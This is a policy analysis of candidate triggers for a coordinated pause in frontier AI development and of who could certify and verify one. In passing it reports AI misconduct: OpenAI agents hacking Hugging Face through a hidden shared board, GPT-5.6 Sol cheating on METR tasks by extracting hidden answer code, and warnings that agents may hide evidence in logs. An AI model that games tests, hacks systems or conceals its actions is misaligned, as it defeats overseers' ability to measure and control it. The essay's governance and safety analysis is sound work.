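GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test text, a fixed sample of its own internal code. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants the shared limits described earlier to be based partly on this score.

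Perplexity is one of the best early warnings because a developer can track it while training a model, long before customers see the model. An improvement also lowers perplexity whether people or AI systems found it, so a limit on perplexity would still apply if AI took over most of the research.

The main weakness of a perplexity trigger is that it misses progress made after pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores. In that time, OpenAI made most of its progress by training models to reason at length, which does not lower perplexity, so the trigger would not have fired. Scores have improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3. However, thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact.

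Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal gains either. No model can reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if that lowest score is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.40.

Comparing companies is harder still, because their tokens can differ in length. Suppose one developer's tokens average 4 bytes of text and another's average 5. If the first developer's model scores 0.80 per token and the second's scores 0.90, the first appears to be ahead, since lower is better. But per byte the first scores 0.20 and the second 0.18, so the second developer's model predicts better. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting scores per byte for this reason, along with finding new test datasets.

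Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. Suleyman says this is close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, as OpenAI and Microsoft have, but thinks Anthropic may be unable to do so before 14 December because of restrictions that follow its stock-market listing. A developer that objects to comparison across companies could still publish the trend for its own models.

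### When AI speeds up AI research

Amodei worries most about recursive self-improvement. General benchmarks can miss it, and Anthropic argues that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. An outsider without access to the work could not repeat the calculation.

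AI can do a larger share of the work without making research faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined Anthropic's claim that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

Controlled experiments have produced less dramatic results. METR (2026) reports that AI tools in early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI tools, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR also warns that AI may have helped more with the developers and tasks missing from the later study.

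Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company tests by looking for a sustained doubling in the speed of progress. METR tried to measure that speed between August and October 2026, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other sources of uncertainty. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

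Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the measured range extends both below and above 2, so if this had been the shared trigger, the developers would probably now be arguing over whether it had fired. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

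Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up also depend on which models the estimator can see. thezvi writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by including more unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

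Before METR published its report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. His second reason has some merit, because helping companies speed up would undermine an effort to slow everyone down. But without that evidence, rivals have to rely on METR's judgement.

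Several other candidate triggers are also hard for outsiders to check, because only the developer has full data on automation, the perplexity of its unreleased models, the computation used in its training runs and the results of its internal safety tests. METR's time horizons and Epoch's capabilities index are easier to check, but mostly after a model is released.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by the useful speed of each chip and the length of the run. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about six days.

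Anthropic's proposed framework from June 2026 uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which companies the rules cover. The Decoder reports that the rules would apply to developers that exceed this threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Using compute to separate frontier developers from small companies is much easier than using it to identify when their models become dangerous, which a trigger must do.

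Compute is a poor way to identify that moment because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. If the amount needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years, well below a limit set at today's figure. Anthropic expects the same trend, and proposes to review its criteria at least once a year and eventually to replace compute with measures of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that much of a system's capability now comes from the software around the model and from the computing power used to run it. They doubt that a regulator could easily keep the criteria up to date.

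A trigger based on a jump in the growth of training compute would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

### Incidents and declarations

A serious incident proves that a danger is real, and rivals can't easily dismiss a public one. But it comes only after the danger has materialized. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and found the board only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

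Whether a dangerous model causes a visible incident also depends partly on luck. If it has a 10% chance of causing one each month, there is a 53% chance that it causes none in six months. An incident is therefore a useful backup to an earlier trigger, but the absence of incidents is poor evidence of safety.

Drafters would have to define how serious an incident must be and how quickly a developer must report it. Anthropic's June framework, as described by The Decoder, proposes giving developers 15 days to report to a government agency, but competitors would not necessarily be informed. Amodei notes with approval that the United States and China are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could spread news of an incident across borders, but it would not oblige anyone to pause.

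A declaration by a government or an expert panel is the easiest signal to see, because everyone learns of it on the same day and the wording can be unambiguous. However, it can be no earlier or more accurate than the evidence behind it. A panel with access to developers' internal models could act months before a public index changed, and could consider dangers that no index covers.

By the start of December 2026, no government or panel was regularly issuing such declarations for all frontier developers. The Indian Express reported that President Trump disagreed with Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so developers could wait a long time for an American declaration.

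### A level or a rate

Most of these measures could serve as either a level trigger or a rate trigger. A level trigger fires when the score passes a fixed point, such as 172 on Epoch's index. A rate trigger fires when the score rises faster than a set limit, such as 25 points in a year.

A trigger based on a capability level is simpler than one based on the rate of progress, and it suits a pause that lasts until safeguards are good enough for models of that capability. But somebody must say in advance which level is dangerous, and Pachocki's uncertainty about what will emerge at 0.70 suggests that nobody can do so with much confidence. A rate trigger doesn't require that knowledge. It fits the idea of pacing, because the worry is that capability is outrunning safety work, wherever the dangerous point lies. Amodei's September plan to limit the rate of unchecked progress is of this type. However,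 a rate trigger would also permit steady progress to any level.

A trigger based on growth over the previous twelve months is also slow to register a change. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates a doubling with an index that rises by 15 points a year and then by 30. Six months after the change, the twelve-month growth will be only 22.5 points, and it will not reach 30 until a full year has passed. By then the index will be 15 points higher than it would have been at the old rate.

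Measuring the rate of progress over a shorter window detects a change sooner but magnifies errors. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Over a year, the measured rate is uncertain by about 2.8 points a year. Over three months, it is uncertain by more than 11 points a year, which is most of the difference between the ordinary rate of progress and double that rate.

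A trigger that compares two growth rates also depends on the baseline chosen. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports. For example, an index that rises by 28.5 points a year is growing at 1.9 times a baseline of 15 points a year, but only 1.6 times a baseline of 18. The developers could avoid disputes over the baseline by agreeing on a fixed limit in points per year when they sign.

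### One measure or several

A trigger that combines several measures can cover the gaps in any single one. For example, METR's template for developers below the frontier lists several conditions, including that the developer has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data. Once any condition fails, the developer must run more intensive evaluations and take other precautions.

How many measures should have to agree? Take three alarms, each with the accuracy used in the earlier game, so that each detects 90% of dangers and has a 6% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, the results are:

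| Rule | Dangers missed | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right, if danger is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one fires | 0.1% | 17% | 60% |
| Two of three fire | 2.8% | 1% | 96% |
| All three fire | 27% | 0.02% | Over 99% |

In that game, developers without a binding promise would obey an alarm only if it was right at least 75% of the time, so they would ignore the "any one" rule. The "two out of three" rule looks by far the best here. But real measures share errors. METR's time horizon, Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of that index all favour tasks that are easy to score, so a model good at such tasks could set off all three without being dangerous. A better combination would draw on different kinds of evidence, such as perplexity, a cyber test and the measured speed of research.

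The developers could also use the measures in sequence, as METR's template does. A rise in the general index or a low enough perplexity would require a developer to let outsiders test its newest internal model within days, and the pause would start if the model failed those tests. Many false alarms from the early measure would then be acceptable, because each would lead to a round of testing rather than stop a training run. This design seems the most promising, provided that the outsiders have access to the internal models and the developers have agreed beforehand on what counts as failure.

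The scores below are judgements about each candidate as it stood at the start of December 2026.

| Candidate | Tracks the danger | Early enough | Outsiders can see it | Hard to move at will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Good: it tests the harm itself | Fair: possible before release, if testers get early access | Poor: developers usually publish at release | Poor: developers can rewrite their own thresholds |
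| METR's time horizon | Fair: it covers long independent work, but not biological misuse | Poor: the scale gives out at about 16 hours | Good for released models | Fair: METR runs the test, but with few long tasks |
| Epoch's index | Fair: it measures ability in general | Fair: the deployment lag uses up much of the warning | Good for released models | Fair: it spreads across many benchmarks, but developers can train for them |
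| Perplexity | Fair: it fell as new abilities emerged, but it misses later training | Good: a developer sees it during training | Poor: only OpenAI and Microsoft have shared comparable scores | Fair: the result depends on the choice of text and tokens |
| Automation of AI research | Good for runaway progress, poor for misuse | Fair: a change in speed takes months to confirm | Poor: Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence | Poor: the company rates its own work |
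| Training compute | Poor: developers keep needing less of it | Good: a developer knows it before training | Fair: outsiders can estimate it roughly from chips and power | Fair: a huge run is hard to hide, but developers can shift work to later stages |
| Serious incident | Good: the danger is no longer hypothetical | Poor: the harm has already begun | Fair: only after somebody discloses it | Fair: faking one is hard, but concealing one may not be |
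| Government or panel declaration | Fair: it is only as good as the evidence behind it | Fair: early only with access to internal models | Good: everyone hears it at once | Fair: developers cannot issue it, but they can lobby |

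## Who certifies the signal and checks that developers have stopped

An early warning that sends outsiders to test a developer's newest internal model is useful only if the testers get access quickly and the other developers accept their verdict. As of the start of December 2026, no organisation was well placed to meet both conditions. The evaluators with the best access could publish their findings but could not require anyone to act on them. The regulator with the strongest powers could use them mainly on models already on sale.

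### The developer and its rivals

A developer knows more about its own model than anyone else does, but it also pays for its own tests, and usually nobody outside the company can overrule its reading of them. Its statements are therefore believable only when they go against its interests. A leading developer that declares its own model dangerous gives up sales, so rivals have good reason to believe it. A trailing developer might gain from a pause, so its warning is less credible. If the leader announces nothing, rivals learn very little. A sensible clause might let any signatory start the pause by reporting that its own model is dangerous, but leave findings of safety to someone else.

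Rival developers have the skill to test one another's models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tried it. In August 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models with some safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were at least as well aligned as its own, and that two others showed some "concerning behavior", especially around misuse. That seems fairly candid for a competitor. But the models tested were already public, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was not yet available for the exercise. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. A rival would have a much stronger motive to misuse its position if it could halt the leader's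 work by finding the leader's model dangerous.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. Their money comes from taxpayers rather than developers, but they still need developers' cooperation. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how they tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024 for biological, cyber and software capabilities. The US institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. The two institutes published their results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, which would be too late for a trigger meant to hold a model back.

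Neither institute can order a company to stop. Their governments can also change the institutes' priorities, and both governments removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk. The panel is the closest existing body to a standing panel with a legal role. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to, and does not oblige other developers to do anything. The Commission's authority over a model that an American company uses only internally is much less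 clear.

### What developers promised embedded evaluators

METR's access to developers grew slowly. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as piloting "informal" procedures, and argues for formal arrangements and access commitments. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal research tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence, but only through other projects with the company.

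The September 2026 commitments were supposed to go much further by placing evaluators inside the companies. Amodei calls these embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. According to The Indian Express, he offered them desks, badges, laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

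Evaluators' right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted developers to have time to fix problems before publication. Yet two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

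The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

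Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic's stated requirements for an evaluator include expertise, access, freedom to publish, no shares in the company, and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR seems to meet the financial requirements. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still depends on developers for access,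 without which it has little to evaluate.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place examiners inside a big bank to notice dangerous risks early, because the bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, but a bank doesn't choose its examiner. The scale also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A larger team doesn't guarantee success either. The main American regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when trades made in London cost the bank about $6 billion.

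Small teams can still find serious faults. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Krell's objection is therefore stronger against an all-clear than against an alarm, because evaluators can raise an alarm after finding one dangerous behaviour but would have to look almost everywhere before declaring a model safe.

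### What OpenAI has given so far

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations can receive partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. OpenAI also presents the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, but that standard is easy to meet because the accord does not specify how outside reviews should work.

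Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it selects the staff whom Apollo can interview. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

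*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot by Transluce. Transluce discloses that it takes no payment, that OpenAI approves its embedded staff, and that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will test at least one internal-only model, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

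Critics saw a retreat from Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that they don't meet the commitment.

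Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the shortfall. For a shared trigger, the most damaging restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal models, because those results could give rivals early warning. Duration also matters, because an assessment that takes four months to report would use up all the warning time in the last section's example. Anthropic's terms come closer to what a certifier needs, because METR can publish its view of the risk without the company's permission.

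METR's opinion does not yet trigger any consequences. OpenAI similarly describes outside assessments as evidence that helps inform deployment decisions, which leaves those decisions with OpenAI. For an evaluator to become a certifier, the developers would have to agree in writing that its announcement starts the pause.

That announcement could be very short, because most of the dispute over publication is about evidence, and a certifier could declare that a model had passed the agreed threshold without revealing how its developer trained it. Secrecy causes a different problem when one certifier covers several companies. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A shared certifier might therefore need a separate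 team in each company, with every team using the same test and reporting only the result.

### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose an evaluator detects 90% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe ones. If 200 of 1,000 situations are dangerous, it raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones. This means 69% of its alarms are correct, below the 75% that the developers in the earlier game needed.

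Now put three such evaluators on a panel that declares danger when at least two agree. If their errors are independent:

- chance of detecting a real danger = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%
- chance of a false alarm = 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8%

The panel of three evaluators, each too unreliable to follow alone, gives about 194 true alarms and 22 false ones. About 90% of its alarms are right, which makes the panel reliable enough to follow.

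This improvement disappears if the panel's members all use the same test or the same data, because they then make the same mistakes. The panel still detects 90% of dangers and raises false alarms 10% of the time. A real panel would fall somewhere between fully independent errors and identical ones. A panel would meet the 75% requirement as long as its members share a single result in less than about 68% of cases and err independently in the rest.

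The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how members of a panel could all make the same errors. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the investigators' third visit, after they had noticed gaps. A panel reading the earlier set would have lacked the same material, however many members it had. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. If all three members of a panel used the same AI model for this, its blind spots could lead two of them to outvote a third who had read the transcripts carefully. Giving each member its own data request and a different method would probably help more than adding a fourth member.

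A single unsuitable member can also make the panel much less reliable. If one member never votes for an alarm, because it is lenient or the developer has denied it access, the other two must both vote for one. False alarms fall to 1%, but the panel misses 19% of dangers. If one member always votes for an alarm, as a rival might, the panel catches 99% of dangers, but only 57% of its alarms are right and the developers ignore it. An agreement should therefore exclude rivals from voting and count a refusal of access as a vote for an alarm, or at least as a breach.

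Of OpenAI's four assessors, METR is studying one large training run, Apollo is looking for subversion, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire is analysing the insides of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Their different methods are good for finding different faults, but they don't form a panel of this kind because nobody has asked them to vote on the same question.

The table compares the candidates as they stood at the start of December 2026.

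| Certifier | Access to unreleased models | Who pays | Who can limit or overrule it | Authority over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | Itself | Its own board | None |
| A rival | None in the 2025 exercise | Itself | The developer, by ending access | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR's donors; developers give free model use | Anthropic can redact but not veto | None |
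| Transluce at OpenAI | At least one internal model for six weeks | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI approves staff, access and redactions | None |
| UK AISI and CAISI | By voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Developers can refuse; governments can redirect the work | None |
| EU AI Office | Legal powers, strongest for models on sale | The EU budget | The Commission and EU courts | Can act on each model in the EU market, but not declare a joint pause |
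| A standing panel | Whatever the developers agree to | Ideally a common fund | Depends on the agreement | Only if the developers grant it |

### When some parties reject the declaration

A declaration can be accurate and still fail if some of the parties deny that anyone had the right to make it. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is an example. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. Under a "snapback" clause in a UN resolution, any participant in the deal that believed another was significantly failing to meet its commitments could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single participant could bring the sanctions back and Iran's allies could not block it.

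France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. UN inspectors had estimated that spring that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, although the deal capped enrichment at 3.67%. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Council's fifteen votes on 19 September, and the sanctions officially returned just over a week later.

Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise this. They argued that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal force. They could make this argument without denying how much uranium Iran had enriched. In October they added that the resolution had expired on schedule.

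The United States had faced a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to use the clause two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but nearly everyone else continued to treat them as lifted.

The snapback clause prevented a veto from blocking it, but left room to dispute who could trigger it. The invented clause is better here because it names the Testing Board and does not rely on one signatory's belief about another. It would still need to say whether the Board's announcement counts if the Board broke its own procedures, or if a signatory that helped to bring the case was itself in breach. Otherwise a developer that wanted to continue could accept the test result but reject the announcement. The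 safest rule is probably for everyone to stop first and argue afterwards, with a quick hearing so that a mistaken stop doesn't last months.

### Checking from inside the company

The inspectors in Iran had a physical material to measure, but anyone checking whether an AI developer has stopped training has to distinguish forbidden from permitted computation, often on the same chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to do this. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs to be built or tested, so verifying that a developer had stopped in 2026 would depend mainly on people and records.

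To check that a company has stopped, embedded evaluators could review the lists of jobs running on its chips, read internal messages and interview engineers. Broad access matters more for this than for certifying danger, because an assessor who can't read internal messages and can talk only to approved staff might never hear about a run the company wanted to hide.

Staff are more likely to expose a forbidden run if more of them know about it. Suppose 50 people know, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that somebody reports it within three months is about 95%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 26%. These numbers are invented, but automating AI research does seem likely to weaken this safeguard.

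Logs may also be unreliable evidence that a developer has stopped. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could begin to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour and argued for treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. A company might believe it had stopped while its agents continued work that its logs didn't show.

### Compute records and chips

An inspector who doesn't trust the logs can compare them with other evidence. The chips in a data centre can do a known amount of work each day. If the chips are busy but the listed jobs account for only about 80% of that amount, the company has to explain the rest. Inspectors can also check the logs for rented chips against cloud providers' bills, although some providers, such as Google and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves.

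Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, developers would keep detailed training records, and inspectors would test whether the records accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 5% of a company's chips, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that had taken part. If the run used only 1%, they would have to check about 300 for the same chance. This works only if the inspectors know about the chips and the developer cannot tamper with the snapshots.

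Power records are easier to collect but show less. Inspectors can use them to tell a busy data centre from an idle one, but not to tell training from customer demand. They may learn more from the network inside the data centre, because large pretraining runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving customers usually involves much smaller groups of chips.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scored attempts, is harder to detect because the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do for customers. Internal use is harder still to detect, because requests from employees and customers can run on the same chips in the same way. An inspector can find out who sent a request only from account records or from people. The invented clause leaves out internal use, which makes compliance easier to check but opens the loophole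 described earlier.

### Checking from outside

A release ban is the easiest commitment for outsiders to check, since a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. They can also see large data centres. Epoch AI estimates their power capacity from satellite images and public documents such as building permits. Such estimates can reveal a new site or a big expansion, but not what the chips inside are doing.

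The limit on training runs during a pause determines how small a hidden site inspectors must be able to find. Suppose a 90-day pause forbids runs above 10²⁵ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example. A developer could complete such a run during the pause with about 3,200 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 4.5 megawatts, which is small for a data centre and easy to miss from space. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the developer would need ten times as many chips and about 45 megawatts. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it permits more training during the pause.

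To find the smaller site, inspectors would need to know where the chips went after the manufacturer sold them. Frontier developers buy chips in large numbers from few suppliers, so sales records could cover most new chips. Older chips, resold chips and chips in uncooperative countries would be harder to trace. The Indian Express reports that a full global pause remains unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check. A short pause among a few American companies that open their logs and admit evaluators would be much easier to check, particularly if it covered only releases and very large pretraining runs.

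## How the signal can be manipulated or misread

Checking whether developers have stopped achieves little if the trigger fired by mistake or failed to fire when it should have. Testers can make honest mistakes about a model, and a trigger that could cost companies billions of dollars would also give people reasons to mislead them.

### Three readings of one model

Suppose developers had promised to pause once any model's time horizon reached 24 hours at a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got three very different time-horizon readings because the model often cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

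| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Met |

If time horizons double every four months, the trigger was about four months away, six months overdue or more than a year overdue, depending on which of the three figures is used. METR considered none of them robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An automatic trigger leaves no room for an experienced evaluator to make that kind of judgement.

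Under METR's standard rule, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so its developer would be further from a pause, even though cheating is a reason to worry about the model. It would be better to count frequent cheating as a separate warning.

The developers could avoid an argument over scoring by registering the rules before anyone tests the model. If they had registered METR's standard rule, the 11.3-hour reading would have stood, and nobody could have chosen another after seeing the results. But the signatories would be bound by that rule even if a new model behaved in a way they hadn't foreseen. They could agree that evaluators will examine a model more closely whenever a reasonable alternative rule would change the answer, though this would require more testing and cause some delay.

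Estimates can be wrong even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. At the same rate of doubling, the two ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart. According to a March analysis by METR (2026), other reasonable choices of curve would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

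A clause can state how much error it allows for. If a cautious 24-hour trigger fired when the top of the interval reached 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would have set it off in February. If a lenient one fired only when the bottom of the interval reached 24 hours, even GPT-5.6 Sol's 71-hour reading would not have been enough. The choice of margin may therefore stop everyone many months too early or too late. A trigger that compares models with one another might need a slightly smaller margin. METR (2026) explained in January that such comparisons are a bit more accurate because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

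The 24-hour trigger was also too high to measure reliably with the task suite METR used in June. That suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and its readings were reliable only up to 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On 20 November, METR published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, so the trigger would have been met, but the update appeared 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

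Replacing a suite can also change the scores of models that haven't changed. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimates for existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. Developers could test several older models on both suites and adjust the threshold to match. This would take time, since METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a single model.

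### Two test set-ups

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's organisers reported two scores for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. A trigger at 80% would have fired only with the second set-up.

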